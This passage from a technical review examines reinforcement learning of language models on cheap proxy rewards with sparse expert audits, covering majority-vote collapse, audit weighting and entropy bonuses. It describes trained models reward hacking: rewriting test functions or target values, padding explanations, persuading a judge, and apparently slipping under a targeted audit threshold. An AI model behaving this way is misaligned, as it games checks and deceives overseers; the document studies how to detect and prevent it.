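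The corrected runs used about 293 audits each with full auditing and about 72 with a quarter of the accepted responses audited. The small difference in their accuracy is hard to interpret, because auditing half of the accepted responses gave 93.9%, less than either. The projection mattered less than the theory might suggest. Without it, the correction ended at 98.4% accuracy with full auditing and 96.1% with a quarter audited, though it took longer.

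This is good evidence that a modest number of audits can keep a policy out of a wrong basin, but the method uses a modified update instead of the plain audited reward. Moya and colleagues divide each audited error by its audit probability, then rescale the whole correction to match the length of the optimizer's step, with a fixed minimum. All accepted responses in a run have the same audit probability, so the rescaling cancels the division. The rescaling prevents the enormous jumps that rare audits cause in the two-action example, but it also makes the average update differ from the one an expert would give by auditing every rollout.

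The experiment also provides little evidence about very rare audits. Each run produced 320 responses, so if the experts had audited each accepted response with probability 0.001, about three runs in four would have had no audits.

### Training on the majority vote

In Moya and colleagues' experiments, the check stayed the same while the policy changed. In majority-vote training, the policy also determines the cheap signal. The model answers each problem several times, and the most common answer becomes a *pseudo-label*, which training treats as correct. Responses that agree with it receive a reward of 1.

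Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, calculates the average update for a problem with two possible answers, A and B. Suppose the model gives A with probability q and answers three times. If all three answers agree, subtracting the group's average reward leaves no update. If two are A and one is B, the update raises the logit of A relative to B by 2/9, multiplied by the learning rate. The opposite split lowers it by the same amount. These splits have probabilities 3q²(1 − q) and 3q(1 − q)², so the average change is

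(2/9) × [3q²(1 − q) − 3q(1 − q)²] = (2/3) × q(1 − q)(2q − 1)

This is positive when q is above one half and negative when q is below it. On average, training pushes the policy towards whichever answer it already gives more often, and the push fades as the policy becomes certain. Ding shows that the direction is the same for larger groups and for GRPO with its usual division by the standard deviation.

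The formula does not include the correct answer. If the right answer is initially the model's most common answer on 80% of such problems, training on each problem separately would bring its accuracy to about 80% and leave it there. Majority voting can improve a model that is often right but inconsistent, but it also makes the model repeat its mistakes more consistently.

Actual runs can end much worse than this. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) report that a general-purpose model with 3 billion parameters improved for a while on science problems, then collapsed after 500 steps as it converged towards a single output. Of the models they tested directly with majority voting, only those with extra mathematical pretraining improved. Ding also cites *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat and colleagues, 2025) for the extreme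 outcome in which a model gives the same answer to every problem.

Such a policy would keep its reward because a model that answers "0" to every mathematics problem agrees with itself every time, as *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) points out. But the formula for one problem doesn't explain how a model would reach this policy, because it predicts that each problem keeps its own preferred answer. A model with different answers to different problems should therefore become certain of all of them.

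### Why more problems can make collapse more likely

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He et al., 2026) reports that majority-vote training was stable with up to 128 problems but consistently led to reward hacking with 512 or more. This is surprising because more data usually makes training safer. Ding proposes that it happens because the problems share parameters.

In Ding's simplest model there are N problems with two possible answers, "plus" and "minus". The preference on problem i is

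z_i = own_i + λ × shared

The first number belongs to that problem alone. The second moves all problems in the same direction, as a general bias towards one answer would, and λ is the strength of the connection. In one pass through the training set, each problem contributes one push to its own number, but all N problems contribute to the shared one. If F(z) is the average push on a problem with preference z, the change over one pass is proportional to

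F(z_i) + λ² × N × (average of F over all problems)

If half the problems lean towards plus and half towards minus, their pushes on the shared number cancel. But random sampling soon shifts that number slightly, say towards plus. Problems that lean towards plus then lean further, and as long as they are undecided, their push gets stronger. Problems that lean towards minus lean less, and their push gets weaker. The average push therefore turns towards plus, which increases the shift.

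For groups of three answers, this amplification occurs while the model gives its preferred answer with a probability between 50% and 79%. Above 79%, a problem's push weakens as the model becomes more certain of its answer, and the imbalance shrinks again. The problems keep their separate answers only if the model becomes certain of them before the shared shift grows large enough to switch the minority to the majority's answer.

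The total amplification during the undecided phase is approximately

exp( λ² × N × ln(F_max / F_start) )

where F_start is the push at the beginning and F_max is the push at 79%, where it is strongest. Take λ = 0.1 and a model that initially gives its preferred answer 62% of the time. The logarithm is about 0.51, so with 100 problems a random shift grows by a factor of about 1.7. With 1,000 problems, it grows by a factor of about 170. The number of problems is in the exponent because every additional problem adds to the push on the shared parameter without making any other problem certain sooner.

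In Ding's simulations, collapse began at an amplification of about 14. With the values above, the threshold was 536 problems. Accuracy stayed near its initial 80% when the number of problems was well below this threshold. Well above it, every problem ended up with the same answer, so the reward rose to 0.999 while accuracy fell to 50%. Increasing the batch from 8 to 128 problems raised the threshold only from 355 to 765 problems. Models that started above 79% certainty never collapsed.

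Sharing can also help. If becoming more certain of one answer also makes the model more certain of its different answers to other problems, the undecided phase ends sooner. Ding finds that when this effect is strong enough, the model does not collapse, however many problems there are.

Ding tested the mechanism on a small Transformer that had to decide whether the first three of six digits had a larger sum than the last three. After some training with correct labels, Ding replaced these with majority votes. In the runs that collapsed, the reward approached 1 and accuracy fell to chance as the model gave the same answer to every input. Collapse was more common with more training problems and with a less certain initial model.

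The strongest evidence comes from changing the network's output. Ding ran the network twice, the second time with the two halves of the input swapped, and used the difference between the results, which cancels out any uniform bias towards one answer. Networks built this way never collapsed. When Ding added a shared bias back, collapse returned, and with a strong enough bias virtually every run collapsed. This is much better evidence of a cause than a correlation between training-set size and collapse would be.

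The numerical predictions were less successful. Ding measured the sharing in each network before training and used it to predict whether collapse would occur in more than half of the runs. The best method was right in 71% of cases, no better than always predicting collapse. One network whose initial certainty implied no amplification still collapsed in 17 of 42 runs. The connections between problems can change during training, which a measurement made beforehand misses, but Ding found little such change in that type of network. Ding did not test pretrained language models, so the account is a plausible but unconfirmed explanation of their collapse.

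### Entropy collapse, a wrong basin or both

In the calculation with three responses, the policy necessarily loses its entropy as it enters a wrong basin, because there is only one accepted error. In the bandit with 48 responses to each prompt, there are 16 accepted errors, so the policy could be wrong every time and still have an entropy of 2.8 nats, compared with 3.9 nats if it chose evenly among all responses. When the policy is trained on the cheap signal, the only pressure toward a single error is the tendency to reinforce whichever is already most common.

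Moya and colleagues' language model is harder to classify because the reported measures (acceptance, correctness and the error share) don't determine entropy. Since finetuning had taught the model to copy the hint, it probably settled on copying. It would then almost always give the same answer to a given prompt, but its answers would still vary across prompts because the hints do.

This distinction between one prompt and many matters for majority-vote training because the reward is highest when all answers to a problem agree, so entropy on each problem falls even in a successful run. Ding's collapsed runs differ in that the answers also stop varying between problems. In the task with two answers, a policy that is certain of every answer but gives each of the two on half the problems has an entropy of zero on each problem and 0.69 nats over all problems together. After a complete collapse,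 both entropies are zero.

Varying the answers between problems doesn't prevent convergence on a wrong rule either. Ding added a bonus that kept the two answers balanced over each batch. The network no longer gave the same answer everywhere, but its accuracy still fell to chance. It had converged on a different rule, giving confident answers that split the inputs evenly but had nothing to do with the sums. This policy had the maximum possible entropy by the pooled measure.

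Variety in the model's reasoning can be just as misleading. Rahman and colleagues trained models on only eight correctly labelled mathematics problems. A Llama model reached nearly its maximum reward after 55 steps, while a Qwen model needed 170 or more, depending on the version. Llama also kept more varied solutions, but it improved by only 11 percentage points on a separate set of 500 problems, compared with about 30 for Qwen. Many of Llama's correct answers came with reasoning that did not support them. The experiment shows that a policy can keep its variety and still learn little of use, though it isn't an example of a misleading cheap signal, because the rewards were accurate.

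A policy can also stop learning without being drawn towards a particular error. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to explain why an access-control program had allowed or blocked an action. The program was simple enough for them to calculate exactly which facts had mattered, so they could train the model on a flawed check while measuring the true quality of every explanation.

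One check rewarded explanations that cited enough facts to settle the decision and did not penalise irrelevant facts. The model learned to pad its explanations, in one case citing eight facts when three mattered. The check's score ended at 0.940, while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Another check tested only whether the model named the right decision. Nearly every response passed almost from the start, so the rewards within a group no longer differed, and 137 of the 150 training steps carried no signal. The true score drifted to 0.714. Training on the exact score raised the true score to 0.871 on average.

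The model settled into padding its explanations, a wrong behaviour that the cheap signal kept reinforcing. The second run stalled: the cheap signal did not distinguish good explanations from bad ones, so the model learned nothing more from it. Neither failure required entropy to fall, because explanations can differ in wording and in the facts they cite while earning the same reward.

As in case A of the two-action example, audits soon find a common false positive, whether it is a padded explanation or the same answer to every problem. A few audits may then be enough to bring back correct responses if the policy still produces some. Otherwise, the expert's verdict can move the policy from one error to the next most common one.

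## How many audits are enough: the experiments

In the two-action example, the expert audited one rollout in a thousand, and most runs ended before the expert had audited the better action. The closest published experiments use expert judgments far more often, on between 1% and about a third of outputs or problems. Their results still conflict on whether that is enough, and much of the conflict comes from how much weight each judgment has in the update.

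### Random audits need the right weight

Li and colleagues ran the most direct tests of random audits. One used Countdown-Code, where the model (Qwen2.5-3B) can cheat by changing the target value in its own file. The other used LeetCode programming problems, where Qwen3-4B can cheat by writing its own version of the function that runs the tests. In both, the proxy reward accepts these answers and the expert rejects them. Training ran for 40 steps of 256 rollouts each, starting from checkpoints that cheated in about a quarter of rollouts. The expert audited 28% of the accepted answers in Countdown-Code and 33% in LeetCode.

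In LeetCode, an accepted answer earned 3.5, an ordinary failure 0.5, and a cheat caught by an audit −2.5, which is as far below a failure as an accepted answer is above it. Random audits with this fixed penalty did not stop the cheating. In six runs, three with audits of whole groups and three with audits of single answers, between 36% and 56% of rollouts were cheats over the last ten steps, compared with 53% without audits. A Countdown-Code run with random audits of whole groups ended at 50%.

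A short calculation explains most of this. Suppose that all accepted answers in a group are cheats and that each has an advantage of A. An audit of the group turns A into −A, because the penalty mirrors the undeserved reward. If a random share p of such groups gets an audit, the average advantage of a cheat is

(1 − p) × A + p × (−A) = (1 − 2p) × A

which is positive whenever p is below one half. With p = 0.33, cheating keeps a third of its original push. The fixed penalty was too small for the number of audits, so the average update was wrong, and less noise would not have helped.

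Dividing the correction by p solves this problem. In Countdown-Code, Li and colleagues used the audited reward with an expert value of −0.8 for a cheat, and cheating fell below 1% in all three seeds. This is the best evidence so far that the audited reward can work in real training, although the expert still checked more than a quarter of the accepted answers.

On 1,000 held-out problems, the three models trained on the audited reward were less accurate than models trained with a full audit of every accepted answer, by 8, 12 and 5 percentage points. These runs also differed in whether GRPO divided by the group's standard deviation. A second comparison removes that difference by applying the correction to a whole group's advantages after the division, which gives the same average update as a full audit. The models trained this way scored 10, 12 and 8 points lower than the fully audited ones.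 Some of their answers had hit the length limit, but letting the models finish them hardly changed the gap.

The second comparison isolates the effect of the audits' randomness, because the average update was correct in both arms. Li and colleagues could not identify which part of the randomness is harmful. A run of 40 steps also cannot show whether the policy had settled on worse behaviour or was only learning more slowly.

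The result also depended on how low a reward the expert gave a cheat. When a cheat earned the same reward as any other failure, 0.2 in Countdown-Code, one run on the audited reward ended with 15% cheating. In LeetCode, the same rule left 21%, 1% and 8% cheating in three seeds, even though the expert audited every accepted answer. With the −2.5 penalty and full audits, no cheating remained in any seed.

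If cheats and failures get the same reward, a group that contains only cheats and failures produces no update. An audit then stops the policy from learning to cheat but doesn't teach it to stop cheating. Some correct LeetCode answers also replaced the test function unnecessarily, and they kept their full reward. In the seed with 21% cheating, 43% of all answers still replaced the test function. So a complete and accurate audit can leave a bad habit in place for some time if the expert rewards cheats and honest failures equally.

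In these experiments, changing the update in another way did not substitute for using the right weight. Moya and colleagues' projected correction had worked in their digit task, but an adapted version ended with 65% cheating in Countdown-Code. The adaptation does not keep the original method's guarantees, so this result is better evidence about how hard the method is to transfer than about the original theorem.

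### Rare severe audits and frequent mild ones

*Rent-Seeking Language Models* varies the audit probability directly. The policy is a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model that answers general requests. The non-expert signal comes from a reward model trained on 3,000 pairs of responses, and the average score of two larger reward models serves as the expert signal. Training lasted 600 steps with 512 rollouts each, and a penalty kept the policy fairly close to its starting model.

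The paper calls the difference between the cheap reward and the expert's reward *rent*. An audited rollout receives the expert's reward minus a fine on any rent above a tolerance:

reward with audit = expert − F × max(0, rent − tolerance)

The main conditions kept p × F at 1, so F was 50 at an audit probability of 2%, 20 at 5%, and 5 at 20%. A rollout with rent one unit above the tolerance would receive a penalty of 50, 20 or 5 if it were caught in an audit.

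This design is closer to the audited reward than it looks, because F = 1/p. Averaging over the chance of an audit gives

average reward = cheap − p × rent − max(0, rent − tolerance)

When rent is above the tolerance, this equals the expert's reward plus the tolerance, minus p × rent. If p is small, the last term is small, so the policy trains on nearly the expert's reward plus a constant for badly overrated outputs. When rent is below the tolerance, the policy mostly trains on the cheap reward. The conditions therefore have similar average rewards but very different amounts of noise.

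Two judge models from another family compared each final policy's answers to 300 prompts with the starting model's answers. The table also gives the share of the gain in cheap reward that the expert's reward did not match. A negative share means the expert's reward rose more than the cheap reward.

| Audits | Approximate number in a run | Win rate over starting model | Unmatched share of the gain |
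|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 66.6% | 0.41 |
| 2% at random, F = 50 | 6,100 | 67.2% | 0.20 |
| 5% at random, no fine | 15,400 | 68.0% | 0.37 |
| 5% at random, F = 20 | 15,400 | 70.9% | 0.21 |
| 20% at random, F = 5 | 61,400 | 71.4% | 0.11 |
| Targeted, F = 20 | 25,200 | 73.1% | 0.05 |
| All outputs, no fine | 307,200 | 75.7% | −0.26 |

Each condition had three seeds, except the full audit, which had two. Across the three random conditions with fines, the win rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for every tenfold increase in audit probability, with a 95% interval from 1.6 to 6.5 points. Most of that rise came between audit probabilities of 2% and 5%. Quadrupling the audits from 5% to 20% added only half a point, though results at 5% varied a good deal between seeds. A straight line through three audit probabilities is a rough summary, and extending it to 0.1% would be unwise.

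The 2% condition is the most informative for rare audits. It halved the unmatched share of the gain, but the model's answers were barely better than without audits. In Countdown-Code, noisy corrections also removed the cheating but left the model less accurate. Rare audits seem to be able to stop a policy from exploiting the proxy reward without teaching it much about what the expert wants.

The paper attributes part of the effect to noise. The most negative advantage in training was −28.7 at an audit probability of 2%, −7.5 at 20% and −1.3 without audits, so a few fined rollouts dominated some updates. More audits also bring more of the expert's reward into training, which could explain part of the gain. The condition without a fine tests this explanation. At an audit probability of 5%, the win rate improved by only 1.4 points without a fine, compared with 4.3 points with one.

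### Random and targeted audits

Random audits treat all outputs alike, but false positives do not all affect training equally. GRPO compares each rollout with the others in its group, so a cheat gains more when most of the others fail. Suppose that k of the 16 answers to a LeetCode problem pass the cheap check and the rest are ordinary failures. The advantage of each passing answer is

√( 15 × (16 − k) / (16 × k) )

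A single passing answer in a group of 16 has an advantage of 3.75. The advantage of each passing answer falls to 1.68 when four pass, 0.97 when eight pass, and 0.25 when fifteen pass. If all 16 pass, every advantage is zero and the group produces no update. Auditing a cheat therefore removes much more undeserved reinforcement when few answers in its group pass than when nearly all do.

Li and colleagues used this to choose which groups to audit. At each step, they audited whole groups in order, starting with those that had the fewest accepted answers, until the budget ran out. With the fixed −2.5 penalty and the same 33% budget, cheating fell to at most 0.16% in all three LeetCode seeds, compared with 36% to 52% when they audited groups in random order. The targeted runs used about 1,350 audits each, roughly 13% of all rollouts, while the random ones used nearly twice as many. The budget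 was a share of the accepted answers, so it shrank as cheating disappeared.

Targeting the audits did not make up for a weak penalty. When a caught cheat received only the same reward as a failed answer, auditing the eight groups with the fewest passes left 46% cheating, and auditing eight random groups left 42%. As cheating spread in such runs, it also appeared in groups where nearly every answer passed, which the targeted audits did not reach.

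A fixed selection rule gives many groups no chance of an audit, so the reward is no longer correct on average. The rule probably worked in LeetCode because the model cheated in the same way across problems, so penalising cheating in some groups made it rarer in all of them. An error that occurred only in groups with many passes could persist.

Audits can be targeted while still giving the right average. In one Countdown-Code run, Li and colleagues audited groups at random, made groups with few accepted answers more likely to be chosen, and divided each correction by its group's probability of being audited. The resulting model scored 6.8 points higher on held-out problems than one trained with equal probabilities, and only 1.2 points lower than one trained with the fixed rule. Choosing the probabilities before training required 5,250 expert verdicts, more than three times as many as the training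 run used. The result is promising, but it comes from a single seed, and it is doubtful that the method saves verdicts overall.

Random audits compared much more favourably with targeted ones in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*. The targeted rule audited a rollout whenever the cheap reward exceeded a second reward model's score by more than a set threshold. Its win rate was 2.2 points higher than with random audits at a 5% rate, but it used 64% more audits. The gain per thousand audits was similar, at 0.26 points for targeted audits and 0.28 for random ones. The paper finds them equally efficient by that measure, but diminishing returns bias the measure towards whichever condition uses fewer audits. Targeted audits had a higher win rate than random audits at a 20% rate, with less than half as many audits.

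The random audits in that paper used a fine scaled to the audit probability, but the random audits that failed in LeetCode did not. When Li and colleagues used a properly weighted random correction on LeetCode, cheating fell below 2% in two seeds and to 3.4% in the third. Much of the advantage of targeting on LeetCode therefore came from compensating for corrections that were too small, though targeting can also reduce noise.

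A predictable rule gives the policy something else to exploit. In the paper, 3.7% more rollouts than expected fell just below the audit threshold under targeted audits, compared with 0.1% under random audits. The interval for the difference narrowly includes zero, so this is only preliminary evidence of evasion. The policy's drift also made the audit rate harder to control. The threshold was set to select 5% of the starting model's outputs, but over training it selected 8.2%.

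### How small the audit budget can get

With the targeted rule and the fixed penalty, the LeetCode experiments showed a sharp threshold between auditing 10% and 20% of accepted answers. Auditing 20% left cheating rates of 0.1% and 0.3% in two seeds, while auditing 10% left rates of 40% and 45%. At 10%, the penalties in audited groups no longer outweighed the rewards for cheating in unaudited groups.

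Fewer audits were enough when the corrections were larger. With 10% of accepted answers audited and the corrections multiplied by 3.1, cheating fell to 0.04%, using about 450 audits in 10,240 rollouts. A random correction with the right average also worked at the 10% audit rate, reducing cheating to 0.8%. Each of these results comes from one seed. They suggest that the number of audits is not a sufficient measure of oversight, because a few audits with large corrections can have the same average effect as more audits with smaller ones.

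A heavier penalty alone was less reliable. With a reward of −11.5 for a caught cheat and a 10% budget, cheating fell to 2% about halfway through the run, then rose to 10% by the end. When Li and colleagues continued training with a fresh optimizer, cheating reached 45% within ten steps. The longer run makes all the 40-step results less certain, since a policy may stop cheating for a while and then start again.

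A developer can partly check in advance whether an audit budget is large enough. Li and colleagues took about 1,000 prompts at the starting checkpoint, added up the advantages that all cheating answers would receive under a given audit plan, and predicted that cheating would disappear if the total was negative. The prediction was right in 33 of 39 runs. They had recorded 16 of the 39 predictions beforehand, and 13 of those were right. But the check needs expert labels for the sampled answers, and it describes only the first update. It wrongly predicted little cheating in the heavy-penalty run that they continued.

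### Why 1% can be enough when 20% is not

In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) describe an experiment where a much smaller share of labels was enough. They trained Qwen3-4B on grade-school word problems, using the same model as the judge. The judge is asked whether an answer is correct, and the reward is the logarithm of the probability it gives to "yes". At first this worked almost as well as training on the true answers, raising accuracy from about 30% to over 90%.

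When training continued far beyond that point, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The policy had learned to persuade the judge by repeating its final answer or by asserting that no other conclusion was possible. Averaging the judgments of four models did not prevent the collapse, but showing the judge the true answer for a small share of the prompts did. Accuracy remained stable with true answers on 10% of prompts and declined slightly with 1%. Rentschler and Roberts plot these results as curves but do not report final accuracies or the number of runs for this comparison, so the difference between 1% and 10% is hard to assess.

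*When Self-Belief Misleads* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite with many more labels. The models trained on about 17,000 mathematics problems, using the majority answer out of eight as the pseudo-label for each problem. In the main experiments, true labels replaced the pseudo-labels on 20% of problems. The table shows average scores on six mathematics benchmarks for Qwen3 models of three sizes.

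| Training | 1.7 billion parameters | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.9% | 14.7% | 25.4% |
| Majority votes only | 23.2% | 32.0% | 36.5% |
| True labels on a random 20% | 22.9% | 32.2% | 35.5% |
| True labels on the 20% with the largest errors | 22.8% | 35.0% | 39.5% |
| CARE, with 20% true labels | 25.7% | 37.1% | 43.6% |
| True labels on all problems | 26.7% | 41.1% | 44.6% |

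Random labels hardly changed the scores and did not prevent accuracy from collapsing later in training. The table would not show this collapse if its scores come from each run's best checkpoint, as the method's stated aim suggests.

The weight of a label accounts for much of the conflict with the 1% result. Wang and colleagues did not divide by the label probability, so with random labels the average reward was

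0.8 × reward from the vote + 0.2 × reward from the true answer

If a group is split between a wrong majority answer and the right one, the wrong answer gets an average reward of 0.8 and the right one 0.2, so the average update still favours the wrong answer. Random labels also help only where the vote is wrong. If it is wrong on 40% of problems, labelling a random fifth of all problems corrects the answer on 8% of all problems and leaves 32% wrong. The failure of random labels here therefore resembles that of random audits with a fixed penalty in LeetCode. It is weak evidence about the audited reward, which would give the right answer the higher average.

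Rentschler and Roberts did not divide by the probability either, but their logarithmic reward can give a true answer a large weight. Suppose a judge that can't see the true answer gives two responses "yes" probabilities of 0.99 and 0.90. Their rewards differ by only 0.095. If the judge sees the true answer and the probabilities become 0.99 and 0.01, the rewards differ by 4.6, or 48 times as much. Rentschler and Roberts also left out GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation, so the larger difference produces a proportionally larger update. With these made-up probabilities, the 1% of groups with true answers would contribute about half as much to the update as the other 99% combined. Wang and colleagues' version of GRPO does divide by the standard deviation, which puts groups with true labels and groups with pseudo-labels on the same scale.

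The kind of error also matters. A persuasive but empty style of answer can work on every problem, so penalizing it on a few problems discourages it on the rest, because they share the same parameters. A wrong majority answer is often specific to its problem, and a correct label for one problem may not help identify the right answer to another. In Wang and colleagues' runs, the accuracy of the pseudo-labels also kept falling before the collapse, because the policy trained on its own mistakes and then repeated them in the next vote. Rentschler and Roberts also let the policy judge itself, but a frozen copy of the judge gave similar results in their shorter experiments. The danger seems to come more from treating the policy's most common answer as correct than from self-judgment.

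Training length could explain some of the remaining difference. Wang and colleagues trained for two passes through their data, about 540 steps. Rentschler and Roberts trained until the version without true answers had collapsed, and their 1% run had not collapsed by then. Because accuracy declined slightly, it is unclear whether the 1% run would have remained stable for much longer.

In both experiments, a true label lets the computer mark every rollout for that problem, including a rare correct one that the majority vote would reject. An expert audit marks only one rollout, so in case B of the two-action example the expert had to happen to audit the rare better action. If none of the eight answers is right, even a true label gives them all the same reward and produces no update.

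### Choosing labels and discarding bad pseudo-labels

To decide which labels to request, Wang and colleagues compare the advantages a group of answers would receive from the pseudo-label and from the true label. They call the distance between the two lists of advantages the *corrective advantage gap*. It is zero if the majority is right. For eight answers, it is about 2.8 if no answer is right, because the true label would then produce no update. The gap reaches its maximum of about 5.7 if five answers agree on a wrong result and the other three are right, because the two lists are then exact opposites.

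Choosing the labels with the largest gaps largely prevented collapse. Choosing at random did not, even in a preliminary test that used the random labels only on problems where the majority was wrong. On the smallest model, however, choosing the largest gaps gave no higher a benchmark average than choosing at random. Li and colleagues also tried this rule in Countdown-Code, where it matched their own targeted audits using 648 labels instead of 1,403.

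This rule cannot save labels in practice, because computing the gap requires the true answer. CARE, the method Wang and colleagues propose, instead trains a small classifier to predict which pseudo-labels are reliable and where a true label would change the update most. It gets true labels for 20% of the problems, keeps the pseudo-labels that look most reliable (for 25% of problems with the two larger models and 10% with the smallest), and leaves out the remaining problems.

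The comparison with randomly chosen labels therefore changes two things at once. Those labels made up 20% of the training signal, while with CARE true labels made up between 44% and 67% of what remained. Every selection rule did better when Wang and colleagues trained only on the problems with true labels than when they added pseudo-labels for all the others, so discarding pseudo-labels helped by itself. Part of the 8-billion-parameter model's improvement from 35.5% to 43.6% is probably due to using fewer pseudo-labels.

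In *TRAPO*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion with labels fixed in advance. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 39.4% after they trained it on 1,000 labelled mathematics problems. Adding 3,000 unlabelled problems, with a reward for confident answers, raised the average only to 40.0%. Their method adds an unlabelled problem only if agreement among the model's answers to it changes during training much as accuracy does on the labelled problems. With the same 4,000 problems, this method reached 42.6%, while the best method trained on 45,000 unlabelled problems reached 38.3%.

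With 4,000 labelled and 12,000 unlabelled problems, the method did better than training on 45,000 labelled ones. But the labels still covered a quarter of the training problems, and training could reuse each one. A developer who pays for a verdict on a single rollout doesn't get a label that can be reused in this way.

### Entropy and timing remain largely untested

Li et al., *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Rentschler and Roberts, and Wang et al. do not report policy entropy among their main results. Any collapse they describe is a fall in accuracy. Wang et al. did use the entropy of a group's answers to choose labels, but that does not show how the policy's entropy changed, and choosing this way did no better than random choice on two of the three Qwen3 models.

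The closest evidence on variety is the share of Countdown-Code problems that a policy solved at least once in eight attempts. Late in training, this share was 3, 9 and 4 percentage points lower with the audited reward than with targeted audits. Narrowing too early would cause such a loss, but so would lower accuracy on each attempt.

Only Li and colleagues used the audited reward itself, and only for false positives. The scaled fines in *Rent-Seeking Language Models* come close to this, but they leave moderate errors mostly uncorrected. None of the four experiments combined rare audits of single rollouts with a good behaviour that the proxy signal fails to reward, the combination that made most runs in case B fail.

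None of the four varied the timing of the expert's judgments while keeping their number fixed. The nearest comparison comes from LeetCode runs with a 20% budget. When Li and colleagues began targeted audits at step 80 of the original run, cheating fell below 0.3% in both seeds. In a pilot that began at step 120, 31% of rollouts were still cheating at the end. The policy in the pilot had 40 more steps to learn the cheat before the audits began, which suggests that cheating is harder to remove when audits start later. But this was a single pilot for another purpose, and the runs did not use a fixed number of audits. A direct test would give two groups of runs the same starting policy and the same number of audits, with the audits early in one group and evenly spaced in the other.

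## Entropy bonuses and their limits

In case B of the two-action example, most runs ended before an expert had audited the better action, because the policy had almost stopped producing it. The usual remedy for a policy that becomes certain too early is an *entropy bonus*, which adds the policy's entropy to the training objective:

J + τH = Σ π(y) r(y) − τ Σ π(y) log π(y)

The weight τ (tau) sets how much reward a nat of entropy is worth. With τ = 0.1, a change that adds one nat of entropy improves the objective as long as it reduces expected reward by less than 0.1.

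*On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) credits the entropy bonus to a 1991 paper by Ronald Williams and Jing Peng. The bonus later became common in systems that learn games and robot control, such as A3C (Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues, 2016) and soft actor-critic (Tuomas Haarnoja and colleagues, 2018). It is less common in language-model training. *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (Shen, 2025) points out that GRPO and several related methods leave it out.

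### The best policy under a bonus

At the optimum, moving a little probability from one output to another can't improve the objective. The derivative of the objective with respect to π(y) is r(y) − τ log π(y) − τ, so r(y) − τ log π(y) has to be the same for every output. Solving for π(y) gives

π(y) = exp(r(y)/τ) / Σ exp(r(y′)/τ)

where the sum is over all outputs y′. The best policy under a bonus therefore never drops an output completely, but it also never settles fully on the best one. Suppose three actions earn 1, 0.9 and 0.1. With τ = 0.1, the optimal probabilities are 73%, 27% and 0.01%. The second action keeps a large share because choosing it costs only 0.1 in reward, while the third nearly disappears.

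An action's share of probability therefore depends on how far its reward falls below the best one, in units of τ. Between audits, if the proxy reward undervalues an action, the shortfall in that proxy reward determines the action's share.

### Why a bonus can speed up learning

The theoretical case for the bonus is strongest when the gradients are exact. For a bandit without a bonus, the 2020 paper by Mei and colleagues proves that the policy's shortfall in reward eventually shrinks no faster than Δ²/(6t), where t is the number of steps and Δ is the gap between the best and second-best rewards. With a bonus, the shortfall in the combined objective shrinks exponentially, at least as fast as a constant times

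exp(−2τηct)

where η is the learning rate and c is a lower limit on the probability of every action during the run.

Without a bonus, the updates fade as the policy approaches certainty. With a bonus, the policy approaches one that gives every action some probability, so the updates keep a minimum strength. But the policy converges exponentially to the biased optimum, and c can be extremely small. The paper also gives a guarantee for training with a bonus and then switching it off, but the first stage needs a number of steps proportional to e^(1/τ), which is about 22,000 for τ = 0.1 and 485 million for τ = 0.05.

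A bonus also shortens plateaus. In the earlier example with exact gradients, a policy needed about 1,050 steps to raise the better action's probability from 0.005 to 0.5. A bonus with τ = 0.1 reduces this to about 740 steps, and one with τ = 0.5 to about 350. However, the larger bonus also keeps the better action's probability from rising above 88%.

Ahmed, Le Roux and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding the Impact of Entropy on Policy Optimization*, tested the effect of an entropy bonus in a five-by-five grid with a good reward in one corner and a poorer one in another. They calculated the gradient exactly, so sampling noise could not cause failures. About 25% of random starting points led to the poorer reward without a bonus, and none did with a bonus that they reduced during training. Around the poorer solution, the original objective was nearly flat and none of the directions they sampled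 improved it, but many improved the objective once the bonus was added.

Ahmed and colleagues then trained simulated robots, setting the randomness of the policy directly. In Hopper and Walker, more random policies ended with two to eight times the reward of the least random ones and tolerated larger learning rates. In HalfCheetah, the final reward was similar at every level of randomness. They conclude that the benefit depends on the environment and is hard to predict from the mechanics of such similar tasks.

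In all of these results, the policy trains on the reward it should maximise. If it trains on a misleading proxy reward instead, the same mathematics describes faster convergence towards what the proxy favours. Any benefit from the entropy bonus must then come from the probability it leaves on everything else.

### How much the bonus helps in case B

In case B, the cheap signal gives H a reward of 1 and G a reward of 0, while the expert values G more highly. Let x again be the logit of H minus the logit of G. A bonus changes the average drift between audits from 0.2 × π(H) π(G) to

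0.2 × π(H) π(G) × (1 − τx)

so the drift stops at x = 1/τ. At that point, G has a probability of 1/(1 + e^(1/τ)). The table shows what this means for an audit probability of 0.001.

| τ | Probability of G | Audits of G per million rollouts | Average wait for an audit of G |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0045% | 0.05 | 22 million rollouts |
| 0.2 | 0.67% | 7 | 150,000 rollouts |
| 0.5 | 12% | 119 | 8,400 rollouts |

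Without a bonus, the wait grows in proportion to the length of the run, so even the smallest bonus eventually makes a difference. A bonus also slows the decline of G toward its final level. With τ = 0.1, the policy produces G about 180 times in the first million rollouts, compared with 66 times without a bonus, and the chance of at least one audit rises from 6% to 17%. With τ = 0.2, the chance is over 99%, so here a bonus does solve the problem of missing audits.

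The effect of the entropy bonus is very sensitive to its weight τ, however, because 1/τ is in the exponent. Doubling τ from 0.1 to 0.2 makes G about 150 times as likely. The effect depends on τ relative to the difference in proxy reward, so a signal that favoured H by 2 instead of 1 would need twice the weight for the same effect.

The bonus also reduces reward after the policy has learned that G is better. If the steps are small enough for the audit noise to average out, the policy effectively trains on the expert's reward, which favours G by 1. The same weight then leaves the same probability on H. With τ = 0.5, the policy would keep choosing the worse action 12% of the time, losing about 119,000 in reward over a million rollouts. With τ = 0.2, the loss would be about 6,700. Developers can reduce τ later, but only if they can tell when the policy has found the better action.

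### A bonus does not make large corrections safe

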